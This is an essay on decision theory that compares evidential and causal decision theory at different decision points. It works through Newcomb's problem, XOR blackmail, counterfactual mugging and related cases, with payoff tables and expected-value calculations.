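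Burgess argues along these lines in *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*. Most analyses of the problem rely on evidence conditional on taking a particular option, and Burgess thinks the assumptions behind this are subtly flawed. An agent who is still deliberating has only the evidence already available, which is the same whichever act she goes on to perform. She doesn't have the evidence that one-boxing would give her, and if she relies only on what she has, two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead.

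Burgess compares Newcomb's problem to Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day. You get the money in the morning and can keep it without drinking the toxin. You therefore have an excellent reason to form the intention but, by the afternoon, no reason to carry it out. Burgess thinks Newcomb's problem likewise gives the agent a reason to intend to one-box but no reason to do it.

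The evidentialist should distinguish what explains the correlation from what justifies the act. The earlier disposition explains why one-boxers usually find a million dollars, but what justifies her one-boxing is what she can now expect given that she does. Similarly, a hiker might follow paint marks to a mountain hut. The marks are a good guide because a warden painted them years ago, but she follows them because she expects to reach the hut. She doesn't need to endorse the warden's choice of route or ask which way she would have gone in his place.

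The objector will reply that following the marks gets the hiker to the hut, whereas one-boxing puts nothing in the box. This is a serious objection, but it is the causal reasoner's objection to acting on evidence about something the act can't influence. It would be just as strong if nobody could have done anything at the first point, so it belongs to the conflict between EDT and CDT and does not show that EDT's reason for one-boxing comes from an earlier viewpoint.

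XOR blackmail also counts against the idea that EDT confuses the merits of an act with those of a disposition. Being disposed to pay has no benefit in this case, since it costs $990 on average and has no effect on the termites. An evidential reasoner who credited her act with the benefits of being disposed to perform it would therefore refuse to pay.

The evidentialist can agree with Burgess that she does not yet have the hypothetical evidence. The student deciding whether to study also has to suppose each act in turn, and nobody objects to that. Burgess's point supports two-boxing only if the agent's actual evidence also fixes the probability of the million whatever she does. Her act would then be no evidence about the million, which contradicts the 99% figures.

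One can accept a common cause and still take only one box. Viger, Hoefer and Viger accept one and argue for one-boxing on the grounds that a rational person's intentions are psychologically coherent over time. They compare a decision to a golf swing, which needs a follow-through even though the ball has already gone. This coherence links the agent's choice to how the predictor reads her. Their one-boxer must consider how the choice fits with her other psychological states over time, whereas an evidential reasoner needs only her present conditional probabilities.

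### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers point out that they end up with a million dollars and two-boxers usually don't. This can sound like a version of the first point, since it seems to recommend being the kind of person for whom the predictor fills the box.

Greene suggests treating the argument as a report of an experiment and asking what the experimenter varies. The experimenter could vary the acts and hold fixed only what is evidentially independent of them, so the prediction can vary too. One-boxing then has the higher average return. This is the comparison EDT makes, and it requires no earlier point. The experimenter could instead vary the agents' decision theories and measure what the theories cause. This experiment has to start while an agent can still adopt a theory that affects the prediction, so it compares theories from the first point. It also favors one-boxing, because an agent's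 one-boxing theory causes the predictor to fill the box.

The taunt could express either argument. Both support one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, but they support different choices in XOR blackmail. Among homeowners who have the letter, payers are $999,000 better off than refusers. Among all homeowners, payers are $990 worse off on average. An evidential reasoner holding the letter can use only the first comparison. A one-boxer who says that her kind of person does better overall is making the second comparison, so she should refuse to pay the predictor.

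Greene favors judging decision theories by their success but does not think Newcomb's problem vindicates EDT, because EDT's success there does not generalize. If both boxes are transparent, evidential and causal reasoners alike take both and tend to end up poor. A defender of a third theory could then use the argument from success against both EDT and causal decision theory.

In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells rejects the argument for a different reason. The argument begs the question if its premise is that a rational choice maximizes expected return, because the expected return on an option is its evidential expected value. Wells therefore restates the argument as an inference to the best explanation, on which the best explanation of one-boxers being richer is that they choose rationally.

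He then describes Bluecomb, in which an observer puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box for people with blue eyes and nothing for anyone else. Suppose blue-eyed people tend to one-box and others tend to two-box. The one-boxers will be much richer, but only because of their eyes, and each of them wastes $1,000. Wells thinks Newcomb's problem is similar. If the predictor uses a brain scan, one-boxers tend to have a neural property that gets them a chance at the million, and two-boxers tend to lack it.

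The dialogue *newcomb university* makes fun of replies like this by imagining electrical outlets that are safe for children, animals and freshmen, and shock only experts in avoiding shocks, because only they put their fingers in them. Yudkowsky and Soares answer more directly that Newcomb's predictor responds to predicted acts, so an agent need only predictably take one box to become rich. Ahmed argues that the appeal to unequal opportunity commits its defenders to saying that certain opportunities are available in "Frankfurt cases", in which a person acts by his own choice but a hidden intervener would have forced the same act on him if necessary.

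Bluecomb is not a counterexample to EDT. As Wells notes, an agent who knows her own eye color gets no evidence about the box from her choice, so an evidential reasoner takes both boxes. The case is a reason not to infer rationality from wealth, but an evidential reasoner doesn't rely on that inference when she one-boxes in Newcomb's problem, so she could give up the taunt and still one-box.

Wells also has a case meant to turn the taunt against her. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a $6,000 check or a $4,000 invoice. The agent can take the box for free or, pointlessly, buy it for $3,000. A reliable predictor has forecast which she will do and operates a light. It turns the light on if it forecast that she would take the box for free and the box holds the check, and off if it forecast that she would buy the box and the box holds the invoice. Otherwise, it tosses a coin to set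 the light. She can look at the light before she decides, or pay $2,000 to decide without looking.

With a 99% reliable predictor, her evidential expected values are approximately:

| | Takes the box for free | Buys the box |
|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the light | $1,000 | −$2,000 |
| After seeing it on | $2,700 | $2,900 |
| After seeing it off | −$3,900 | −$3,700 |

Before looking at the light, she prefers to take the box for free, but after looking she prefers to buy it, whatever she sees. Her preference can reverse because her choice is evidence about the light. If she buys, the light is probably off, which is bad news about the box. Once she has seen whether the light is on, her choice is no longer evidence about it, and buying looks slightly better than not buying.

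She can foresee all this, so she pays the $2,000 to avoid looking, then takes the box for free and loses $1,000 on average. A causal reasoner looks, takes the box for free and gains $1,000 on average. Everyone has the same chance of getting the check, so Wells concludes that the difference in wealth here does reflect a difference in rationality.

An evidentialist might complain that she loses only because she cannot bind herself to look and then take the box for free. Wells replies that causal reasoners can't bind themselves either, and they still do better. *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* defends EDT by distinguishing four decision problems that Wells's example might be, and arguing that followers of EDT do at least as well as followers of CDT in each.

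Whoever is right about the money, the table is another case in which EDT does not defer to an earlier judgment at the second point. If the evidential reasoner deferred to the judgment she made before seeing the light, she could look at it for free and ignore it. She pays to keep it hidden because she expects that, if she saw it, she would act on the evidence she then had.

### One-boxing without managing the news

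People can one-box for several different reasons, so we learn little about someone's reason from seeing her do it. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) use this point in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* to argue that Lewis was right that EDT manages the news, but picked a poor case to show it. Cohesive decision theory one-boxes because the agent would have wanted to bind herself to do so at the beginning of her life. Functional decision theory one-boxes because the prediction depends on the output of her decision procedure. Neither theory values one-boxing as good news.

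*Two-boxing is irrational* argues against two-boxing without relying on a prior plan or EDT's formula. A man who has decided to take both boxes, but has not yet taken them, aims to get $1,000 more than he would get otherwise. Describing this aim requires a subjunctive conditional. According to the article, such an aim justifies an act only if it gives rise to another aim that the act fulfils and that one can describe without a subjunctive conditional. The article argues that the two-boxer has no such further aim.

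Isaacs and Levinstein propose a case to isolate news management, one in which no rival theory agrees with EDT. Captors toss a fair coin and will torture John if it lands tails. Before he learns the result, he goes through two rounds in a cell. In each round, a light flashes red with 90% probability if the coin landed tails and 10% if it landed heads, and otherwise flashes green. When John sees red, he may pay $1 to rig the device so that any later flash is red too. The captors erase his memory between rounds, and he is certain that he always makes the same choice when he sees red.

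John sees a red light. If he refuses to pay, he should be 90% confident that they will torture him. If he pays, the red light is weaker evidence of tails, because he may be in the second round, looking at a light he rigged himself. His confidence in torture is then about 87%, assuming he considered the two rounds equally likely before he looked. An evidential reasoner who cares enough about avoiding torture therefore pays, although the dollar does nothing to prevent it. Under both causal and functional decision theory, he should keep his money.

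Isaacs and Levinstein think this is worse than paying to keep the contents of Newcomb's closed box secret, which at least protects the agent from a later choice she does not want to make. They also prefer this example to XOR blackmail, because John needs no exotic predictor and only has to know how he behaves. But they acknowledge that their calculation depends on a disputed view of evidence. On a rival view, seeing red tells John only that the light flashes red at least once, and paying then brings him no better news than refusing. They also grant that a ratifiability requirement would plausibly change EDT's verdict.

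If their calculation is right, EDT again recommends different choices at the two points. Before the coin toss, John's chance of torture is 50% under either policy and paying costs money, so an evidential reasoner would choose the policy of refusing.

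## Why Newcomb's problem does not separate the two conflicts

Before the predictor acts, evidential and causal reasoners both rank one-boxing above two-boxing as a policy. In front of the boxes, the evidential reasoner still takes one, but the causal reasoner takes both. The grid for Newcomb's problem is therefore:

| | Judged from the first point | Judged from the second point |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | One-box | One-box |
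| CDT | One-box | Two-box |

CDT is known for taking both boxes, but it one-boxes in the left-hand column because the agent's policy can still influence the forecast at the first point. Suppose the predictor will scan her brain and read her policy with 99% accuracy. Before the scan, a policy of one-boxing is worth $990,000 to a causal reasoner and a policy of two-boxing is worth $11,000. An evidential reasoner gets the same values when she is already in front of the boxes, but the causal reasoner gets them by counting the effects of her policy.

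These figures assume that she will do what the policy says. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, Schwarz calls a plan "rationally choosable" if it would be rational to choose it in a hypothetical problem whose options are all the possible plans, and "rationally implementable" if the agent could rationally follow it at each step. For a causal reasoner, one-boxing is choosable but not implementable.

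The grid above is for the usual version of Newcomb's problem, in which the forecast is based on a brain scan. If the forecast depended instead on something the agent could not influence even at the first point, such as her parents' genes, CDT would recommend two-boxing from both points, just as it recommends smoking from both points in the smoking lesion. The entry would then show only the conflict between theories.

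In that version, both conflicts involve the same cell, CDT at the second point, which disagrees with both EDT at the second point and CDT at the first. So someone who takes one box may be rejecting causal reasoning, or she may be reasoning causally and deferring to the first point. But someone who accepts the 99% figures and still takes both boxes is neither following EDT nor deferring to the first point.

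### One-boxers who are not evidentialists

Few of Schwarz's undergraduates one-boxed for evidential reasons, which shows that the second kind of one-boxer exists. Schwarz reports that, after some discussion, many of his one-boxers agreed that their reasoning also supports taking one box when both boxes are transparent. An evidential reasoner would take both transparent boxes because she can already see what is inside, so these students cannot have been relying on EDT.

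This is Schwarz's impression of one class, without a head count, and the students reached their view while arguing with him. But he adds that he had not realized this in earlier years, which suggests that the difference is easy to miss when students only vote for "one box".

Some philosophers also one-box without being evidentialists. Schwarz cites Wolfgang Spohn, who thinks we should all bind ourselves to one-boxing in advance, even if we have no idea we will ever meet a predictor. Spohn presents this as advice for causal decision theorists. Schwarz disagrees, though he accepts that an agent who knew about the game in time and could bind herself should do so.

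*The entangled dimensions of decision theory* helps to explain why the two kinds of one-boxer are hard to tell apart. It separates the question of what an agent should suppose when she weighs an option, on which EDT and CDT differ, from the question of how her choices at different times should fit together. It describes four kinds of agent who answer the second question differently. A naive agent solves the problem afresh at each point and does not allow for her later changes of mind. A sophisticated agent predicts her later choices and plans around them. The other two are McClennen's resolute agent, who sticks to her earlier plan, and the updateless agent.

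If all four agents reason causally, they behave differently in Newcomb's problem. The naive agent plans to take one box and then takes both. The sophisticated agent foresees that she would do the same, so she binds herself to one-boxing if she can and otherwise takes both. The resolute agent one-boxes if she made her plan in time to affect the prediction, and the updateless agent one-boxes regardless. If all four reason evidentially, they one-box, so an observer could not tell them apart by their choices.

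### Why evidential decision theory needs new information to change its verdict

EDT's row agrees with itself for a reason that extends well beyond Newcomb's problem. Write Pr₁ for the agent's probabilities at the first point and *E* for everything she learns between the two points. If she will observe the same thing however the round goes, a policy comes down to a single act, *a*, and its value from the first point is:

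$$V_1(a)=\sum_{s}\Pr\nolimits_1(s\mid a)\,u(a,s)$$

By the second point she has updated on *E*, so the act is worth:

$$V_2(a)=\sum_{s}\Pr\nolimits_1(s\mid a,E)\,u(a,s)$$

Provided that she still wants the same things, the utilities have not changed. The two sums are then equal for every act if:

$$\Pr\nolimits_1(s\mid a,E)=\Pr\nolimits_1(s\mid a)\quad\text{for every state } s \text{ and act } a$$

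In Newcomb's problem, the agent learns from *E* only that the predictor has made its forecast and that the boxes are in front of her, which she knew would happen. The probability of the million is still 0.99 if she one-boxes and 0.01 if she two-boxes. The formula doesn't depend on whether the forecast is in the future or the past, so EDT must rank the acts as it ranked the policies.

The derivation assumes that settling on a policy and performing the act are equally good evidence about what is in the box. If the predictor could read an agent's plans but not foresee last-minute departures from them, the two would differ slightly as evidence, but only for agents who sometimes depart from their plans.

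The last condition has to hold for each act separately, because *E* can leave the overall probability of each state unchanged and still change its probability given each act. This happens in XOR blackmail. Suppose that, before any letter arrived, the homeowner thought she was equally likely to be someone who pays and someone who refuses. The probability that she has termites and gets a letter is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. The probability that she gets a letter is 0.005 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.5. After the letter arrives, the probability of termites is 0.005 / 0.5, which is still 1%. But given the letter, termites are certain if she refuses and impossible if she pays, so EDT's recommendation changes from refusing to paying.

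*E* also includes what the agent learns about herself. If she discovers a tickle only after the prediction, and it gives her all the evidence about the box that her act could have given, EDT recommends one-boxing from the first point and two-boxing from the second. The top row would then also contain a conflict between decision points.

Letting the agent see inside the closed box has the same effect. In Isaacs and Levinstein's "Optional Newcomb", she can pay to keep the contents secret. An evidential reasoner pays because she cannot commit beforehand to one-boxing whatever she sees. She agrees with her earlier self unless someone opens the box.

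The derivation above rules out only one source of inconsistency over time for EDT, the mere passing of the first point. EDT may still be inconsistent for other reasons. *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024) discusses recent charges that EDT and CDT are both dynamically inconsistent, which means roughly that an agent can prefer a plan at the start and later prefer to depart from it. It argues that, under the assumptions about belief that support these charges, every decision theory that satisfies two attractive postulates faces a similar problem.

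### Why causal decision theory can change its verdict without new information

Isaacs and Levinstein write the two theories in a form that makes the asymmetry easy to see. They divide each state into upstream factors *K*, which the agent's act does not influence, and downstream factors *C*, which it does:

$$V(a)=\sum_{K}\Pr(K\mid a)\sum_{C}\Pr(C\mid K,a)\,u(K,C,a)$$

$$U(a)=\sum_{K}\Pr(K)\sum_{C}\Pr(C\mid K,a)\,u(K,C,a)$$

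The formulas differ only in the probability of *K*. At the first point, the agent's policy causally affects the contents of the closed box, so the contents belong to *C*, and in both formulas their probability depends on what she chooses. By the second point, the contents belong to *K*.

EDT gives the same verdict wherever one draws the line between upstream and downstream, because Pr(*K* | *a*) times Pr(*C* | *K*, *a*) is always Pr(*K*, *C* | *a*). CDT replaces Pr(*K* | *a*) with the unconditional Pr(*K*), so its verdict can change when the line moves, even though the agent has learned nothing.

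*A robust resolution of Newcomb's paradox* (Weber 2016) models the predictor as a player in a game and shows how much influence a causal reasoner needs before she will take one box. She assigns a probability *p* to the possibility that the predictor will see what she chooses and can still change what is in the closed box. If the transparent box holds *r* and the possible prize is *R*, taking one box instead of two gains her *pR* − *r* on average, so she takes one box if *p* is at least *r*/*R*. With $1,000 and $1,000,000, that threshold is 0.001.

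An evidential reasoner needs a gap of more than 0.001 between her two conditional probabilities, so her threshold is essentially the same as the causal reasoner's. She measures how strongly her act is correlated with the million, while the causal reasoner measures how much her act raises its chance. In the brain-scan version, both figures are 0.98 at the first point. At the second point, the evidential reasoner's figure is still 0.98, but the causal reasoner's is zero because the problem stipulates that nobody can change the contents by then. Weber offers his threshold as a resolution of the paradox, but with *p* at zero his agent takes both boxes, as any causal reasoner would.

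A predictor does not have to act between the two choices for CDT to change its verdict. Arif Ahmed's "Newcomb Insurance", which Schwarz discusses, puts the prediction before both of them. The transparent box is empty, and the closed box contains $100 if the predictor forecast one-boxing. After choosing her boxes, but before seeing what she has won, the agent bets on whether the forecast was right. A bet that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. Her total payoffs are:

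| | Forecast: one-box | Forecast: two-box |
|---|---|---|
| One-box, bet on "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| One-box, bet on "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Two-box, bet on "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Two-box, bet on "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

For a causal reasoner, both rows with a bet on "right" are bad plans. The last row beats the first by $50 whatever the forecast was, and the second beats the third by $50. But once she has chosen her boxes and has to bet, she is still 99% confident in the predictor. Betting on "right" now has an expected gain of $24, and betting on "wrong" has an expected loss of $24, so she bets on "right". She has learned only what she herself chose, but she can no longer change that choice.

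EDT does not have this problem here. With a 99% accurate predictor, an evidential reasoner values the four plans at $123, $75, $25 and −$23. She plans to take one box and bet on "right", and she still wants to make that bet when the time comes.

Ahmed uses the case against the simplest argument for two-boxing, which is that one should not choose an act while knowing that some particular alternative would have turned out better. He thinks that whatever supports this rule for single choices also supports it for sequences of choices, where CDT violates it. Schwarz replies that the agent never controls the whole sequence, just as one player in a Prisoner's Dilemma cannot bring about an outcome that requires the other's cooperation. He also finds that whether the plan and the later choices agree depends on how CDT treats an agent who remains undecided. They agree on some versions of CDT, but not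 on the one he prefers.

### Newcomb's problem as a time-consistency problem

Economists call the bottom row of the grid a time-consistency problem. A person has one when what she wants to do at the moment of choice differs from what she would earlier have wanted herself to do. In *Newcomb's problem is just a standard time consistency problem*, the economist Basil Halperin argues that Newcomb's problem is only this kind of problem. In his view, the agent should take both boxes if she is choosing in the moment, but should commit to one box if she is deciding beforehand and can commit herself. He thinks people find the case puzzling because descriptions of it switch between the two times, and that once a description specifies the time, textbook expected utility theory answers the question without any new decision theory.

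The parallel he relies on comes from monetary policy. Roman Frydman, Gerald O'Driscoll and Andrew Schotter drew it in 1982, and John Broome restated it in 1989. As Weber summarizes Broome's version, a government decides whether to expand the money supply, and the effect depends on what the public expected:

| | Public expected no expansion | Public expected expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Do not expand | No change (second best) | Recession (worst) |
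| Expand | Higher employment (best) | Inflation (third best) |

The rankings match Newcomb's payoffs, with expansion in the place of two-boxing. Whatever the public expected, the government does better by expanding. But if the public understands this and expects expansion, the result is inflation. If the government could bind itself not to expand, and the public knew it had done so, the government would get the second-best outcome instead of the third. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in 1977 that a government unable to commit to its future actions can do worse than one that can, even if it plans as well as possible.

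Halperin is right that causal reasoners face a time-consistency problem in front of the boxes, and that they would pay for a way to bind themselves before the scan. He is also right that people mix up the two times. Schwarz's students, for example, argued for one-boxing in front of the boxes on the grounds that committing to it beforehand would have been wise.

But Halperin's reading leaves out the top row. He argues for two-boxing in the moment because the agent's choice cannot alter the atoms in the closed box. An evidential reasoner agrees but still takes one box, because her reason for doing so does not depend on altering them. So her answer does not depend on when she is asked. Halperin lists EDT among the new theories that people developed to recommend one-boxing, though Richard Jeffrey had published the theory behind it in 1965, four years before Nozick's article. Halperin also admits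 that he cannot work out what "causal" and "evidential" mean in the contexts he cares about. His "standard decision theory" is CDT, at least in its verdict once the boxes are filled.

The same gap appears in the central-bank version. If the government reasoned evidentially and regarded its final decision as good evidence of what the public had expected, it would decline to expand even at the last moment, without any commitment. A real government may have good reason not to see its decision this way. The public bases its expectations on announcements and incentives that the government also knows about, so the final decision may give the government no further evidence. This is the tickle defence applied to a central bank, and it has to be argued for because it does not follow from the table.

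A shared ranking of outcomes also does not make the two problems "completely equivalent", as Halperin calls them. If forecasts are always right, only the second-best and third-best outcomes can occur, so the ranking is enough to determine which choice is better. If forecasts can be wrong, the sizes of the payoffs matter as well. For example, if the transparent box holds $500,000 and the predictor is right 60% of the time, the four outcomes keep the same order, but one-boxing is worth $600,000 on average and two-boxing $900,000. Two-boxing is then the recommended choice in all four cells of the grid, and nobody has a time-consistency problem.

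In Halperin's other example of time inconsistency, he would like his future self to eat only half of a cookie, but he will eat the whole thing if someone puts it in front of him. That sounds like a change in what he wants, whereas the causal reasoner in Newcomb's problem wants money throughout. Her verdict changes only because she loses her influence over the forecast.

On a more recent version of the time-consistency reading, an agent who has free will when she faces the boxes can trick the predictor, so she should take both, while an agent who has bound herself, or who cannot help being predictable, has no decision to make. This leaves out an agent who can take one box or both and believes that the predictor has probably foreseen whichever she chooses. A regular customer at a restaurant still chooses from the menu, even if the waiter is nearly sure what she will order.

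Halperin suspects that people who work on Newcomb-like problems are looking for a decision theory that never has time-consistency problems, and he calls the search a fool's errand. EDT's reason for one-boxing does not depend on avoiding such problems, and EDT does have them. Under EDT, the homeowner would choose refusal as the better policy in advance, but would pay once the termite letter arrived.

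### Points of intervention

Theories can be sorted by where they place a hypothetical change in the causal chain leading to a choice, rather than by time. An agent's character shapes how she decides, which produces her act. In the brain-scan version, the forecast is caused by some part of this chain before the act. CDT considers a change to the act with everything earlier held fixed, so taking both boxes gains $1,000. If a theory instead considers a change to the agent's character before the scan, a one-boxing character gains her the million.

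Under functional decision theory, the agent imagines its decision procedure giving a different output. Isaacs and Levinstein describe the theory's formula as looking just like the causal one, except that upstream and downstream are relative to the procedure. The forecast is upstream of the physical act of taking the boxes but downstream of the procedure. Counting it as downstream requires a broader notion of influence than ordinary causation. EDT differs from all of these theories because the agent supposes that it performs the act and considers what else would then be likely, without imagining an intervention anywhere.

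It also helps to sort the problems by their payoffs and by the causal structure behind the correlation. Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion can have the same payoffs but differ in causal structure. Theories that intervene on a policy therefore treat them differently, while EDT without the tickle defence treats them alike.

A theory can assess rationality at more than one point of intervention, and its standards may then conflict. Someone might hold that two-boxing is the rational act in Newcomb's problem and that a one-boxing character is the rational one to have, without any further standard for ranking the two. Halperin also gives different answers to different questions, but thinks that separating the questions removes the puzzle. On this pluralist view, a person in front of the boxes can fall short by one standard or the other whatever she does. An evidential reasoner facing a closed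 box has no such conflict between plan and act, because the act she prefers now is the one she would have planned.

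## How counterfactual mugging separates them

In XOR blackmail, EDT's verdict changes between the two decision points, and it also differs from CDT's once the letter arrives. In counterfactual mugging, EDT's verdict still changes between decision points, but it matches CDT's.

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the case. Omega, a predictor that the agent knows to be honest, tells her that it has tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so Omega asks her for $100. Had it landed heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, but only if it predicted that she would pay the $100 after tails. Omega can work out what she would do if asked, even when it never asks. She first hears of the game when Omega tells her the result, and she will never meet Omega again.

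| | Heads (50%) | Tails (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Policy of paying | She receives $10,000 | She loses $100 |
| Policy of refusing | Nothing happens | Nothing happens |

She makes a choice only after tails. After heads, Omega decides whether to give her the money based on what it thinks she would have done after tails.

Earlier versions of the case existed. A comment in the *counterfactual mugging* thread cites a 2007 report by the philosopher Kenny Easwaran about Josh von Korff, then a physics student at Berkeley. Von Korff wanted a rule under which an agent one-boxes in Newcomb's problem but smokes in the smoking lesion, and he proposed planning all future decisions in whatever way looks best now. He noticed that this rule has odd consequences. In his example, a traveler in ancient Greece meets either a beggar or a god each day. She may give the beggar a penny, and the god gives her a gold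 coin only if she would have given a penny to a beggar. Under von Korff's rule, she should give the penny even if she cares only about herself.

### The verdict at each point

With a perfect predictor, the two policies have these values at the first point:

$$V_1(\text{pay}) = 0.5\times 10{,}000 + 0.5\times(-100) = 4{,}950$$

$$V_1(\text{refuse}) = 0$$

A causal reasoner gets the same figures if her policy can influence Omega's prediction. Whether it can depends, as in Newcomb's problem, on how Omega makes the prediction. If Omega relied on her parents' genes, a policy of paying would cost her $50 on average and bring her nothing, so CDT would recommend refusing both before and after she learns the result of the coin toss. The usual version assumes that Omega responds to something her policy can affect.

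By the second point, she knows that the coin landed tails. If she pays she loses $100, and if she refuses she loses nothing:

$$V_2(\text{pay}) = U_2(\text{pay}) = -100$$

$$V_2(\text{refuse}) = U_2(\text{refuse}) = 0$$

The two theories have nothing left to disagree about. They differ over which probability to give the prediction, but after tails the prediction makes no difference to how much money she has. The entry on counterfactual mugging at LessWrong likewise gives "no" as the answer of both theories, and adds that people generally agree one should commit to paying if one gets the chance beforehand. The grid is:

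| | Judged from the first point | Judged from the second point |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | Pay | Refuse |
| CDT | Pay | Refuse |

In counterfactual mugging, the answers match within each column of the table but differ within each row. An agent's answer to Omega therefore shows which point she judges from, but not whether she reasons evidentially or causally.

We can measure the conflict by how much she would pay at the first point for a device that binds her to the better policy. In Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, a causal reasoner would pay up to $979,000, because she foresees that she will otherwise take both boxes. An evidential reasoner would pay nothing, because she will one-box anyway. In counterfactual mugging, both would pay up to $4,950.

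### How accurate Omega has to be

Suppose that Omega is right with probability *p*, whether the agent would pay or refuse. After heads, someone who would have paid gets the $10,000 with probability *p*, and someone who would have refused gets it with probability 1 − *p*, because Omega sometimes takes a refuser for a payer. The values at the first point become:

$$V_1(\text{pay}) = 5{,}000\,p - 50$$

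$$V_1(\text{refuse}) = 5{,}000\,(1-p)$$

Paying does better on average when 5,000(2*p* − 1) is more than 50, so *p* must exceed 0.505. The threshold in Newcomb's problem was lower, at 0.5005, because the $1,000 in the transparent box is only a thousandth of the million, whereas the $100 here is a hundredth of the possible reward. The coin doesn't affect the threshold because it halves both the expected cost and the expected reward.

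Once the coin has landed tails, Omega's accuracy is irrelevant, because paying costs $100 whether Omega is infallible or guesses at random. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, a more accurate predictor strengthens the evidential reasoner's case for one-boxing even when she is already standing in front of the boxes.

### Why updating reverses EDT's verdict

EDT gives the same verdict before and after the agent learns something if the new information leaves Pr(*s* | *a*) unchanged for every state and act. In counterfactual mugging, learning that the coin landed tails changes some of these probabilities. For example, the state in which the coin lands heads and Omega predicts that she would pay has probability 0.5, given that she pays, before she updates on tails, and zero afterwards.

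Only the probability has changed. Her preferences, the payoffs and the formula are the same as before. If she put the old 0.5 back into the formula when Omega asked for the money, she would get $4,950 again and hand it over. This is roughly how she would decide under an updateless theory.

The reversal differs from the one in the tickle defence, where the agent learns something about herself and her act stops being evidence about the prediction. In counterfactual mugging, her act is still just as good evidence about the prediction. If she pays, she can be certain that Omega would have predicted it. But that prediction would have brought her money only if the coin had landed heads, and she knows it landed tails.

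Omega asks for money only after tails, so she can infer from the request how the coin landed, even if Omega doesn't announce it. *SUDT*, which sets out a simple updateless theory, describes the same inference in a related problem with a million people. Anyone who updates on being asked becomes nearly certain of the coin's result, so the updateless answer looks wrong to them.

*Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* raises the question of where the 0.5 comes from. Nesov's agent hears about the coin and its result in the same conversation, so she may never have been 50% confident of heads. But the left-hand column doesn't require her ever to have been at the first point, just as it didn't when the predictor acted before the agent was born.

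*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a card game that it calls equivalent to counterfactual mugging, but without Omega's announcement. Alice draws a card that is either high or low, and she may show it. Bob, who is very good at predicting how she plays, then gives his probability that the card is high, and Alice loses the square of that number in dollars. If she shows low cards and hides high ones, Bob can infer that a hidden card is high. She then loses nothing on low cards and $1 on high ones, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows a card, Bob can only give a probability of 0.5, and she loses 25 cents every time. So before the draw, she prefers to hide whichever card she gets. Once she holds a low card, however, she can save 25 cents by showing it, and both theories recommend that she does.

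### Deciding before she hears the result

Between the two points, the agent loses her influence over the prediction and also learns how the coin landed. To see which change matters to which theory, suppose they happen one at a time. Omega has made its prediction and tossed the coin, but nobody has told her the result. She must now sign a form that settles whether she will pay if the coin landed tails. Omega predicted what she would sign, taking into account everything she would know when signing. Let *h* be her probability that the coin landed heads. It is 0.5 if she knows only that the coin is fair, and lower if someone has given her a hint that it landed tails.

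With a perfect predictor, an evidential reasoner calculates:

$$V(\text{agree}) = 10{,}000\,h - 100\,(1-h)$$

$$V(\text{decline}) = 0$$

Agreeing is better than refusing whenever *h* exceeds 100/10,100, or about 0.0099. Agreeing is worth $4,950 at *h* = 0.5, and still worth $1 when she is 99% sure that the coin landed tails. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, the threshold rises only to about 0.0101. EDT therefore switches to refusing only when she is almost certain of tails.

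The causal reasoner needs the probability that Omega predicted payment, which is already fixed. Call it *q*, and assume that it does not depend on how the coin landed:

$$U(\text{agree}) = 10{,}000\,hq - 100\,(1-h)$$

$$U(\text{decline}) = 10{,}000\,hq$$

Declining is better by 100(1 − *h*), so she declines for every *h* below 1. A hint that makes heads more likely shrinks the difference but can't reverse it, because signing has no effect on whether she gets the $10,000. She declines at *h* = 0.5, before she has learned anything about the coin.

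The two theories therefore change their verdicts at different moments:

| | EDT | CDT |
|---|---|---|
| Before the prediction | Pay | Pay |
| Prediction made, result unknown | Pay | Refuse |
| Result known to be tails | Refuse | Refuse |

The middle row is Newcomb's problem with a coin toss added. Someone who pays at this stage could be an evidential reasoner who has never considered deferring to an earlier point of view. Paying rules that out only when she knows that the coin landed tails.

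So the theories come to agree at the second point in two steps. CDT's verdict changes when the agent loses her influence over the prediction, as it does in Newcomb's problem, and EDT's verdict changes when she updates on the coin. Updating doesn't change what the causal reasoner does, since she had already decided to refuse.

### Other reasons to pay

People who say they would pay may be thinking of benefits that the case is supposed to exclude. If any of these benefits remains, paying could be the best act at the second point, and it would no longer show that the agent defers to the judgment made at the first point.

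One is repetition, since paying now might help her if Omega comes back. Suppose Omega will use her record to predict her behavior in the next round, and so will expect her to do whatever she does today. Paying $100 today then gets her a 50% chance of $10,000 in that round, worth $5,000 on average. CDT is enough to justify paying today if the chance of a next round is more than 2%. LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* reports Yudkowsky's view that most people would agree to pay if Omega were a regular part of their environment and often made such requests. This is a reason to be careful with intuitions about the case, since people are used to dealing with others who remember how they behave. Nesov excludes repetition by saying that the deal is unique.

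Reputation can also give you a reason to pay. A reader of Nesov's post imagined a lottery company that sells $100 tickets for a $10,000 prize and brings the last two to your house while you are out. Your neighbor Bob buys one on your behalf, it loses, and he asks you for his $100. The odds and sums are the same as Omega's, and several people in the discussion thought that you should pay him. But another reader replied that you will go on living next to Bob and would like him to do you similar favors in the future. It is also unclear whether getting the prize depends on your willingness to pay, as it does with Omega. Bob might well have handed over the winnings even if you were the kind of person who would not have repaid him.

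The thought experiment must also rule out prior commitment, so Nesov has the agent learn about the game only after the coin toss. Nesov describes an agent who instead learns about it in advance and signs a contract with a third party, under which she loses $1,000 if Omega asks for the money and she refuses. After tails, paying costs her $100 and refusing costs her $1,000, so she should pay under both theories. This contract only changes the payoffs and leaves her free to refuse, whereas a binding commitment would leave her nothing to decide. In either case, we could not infer from her payment how she judges the choice Omega gives her.

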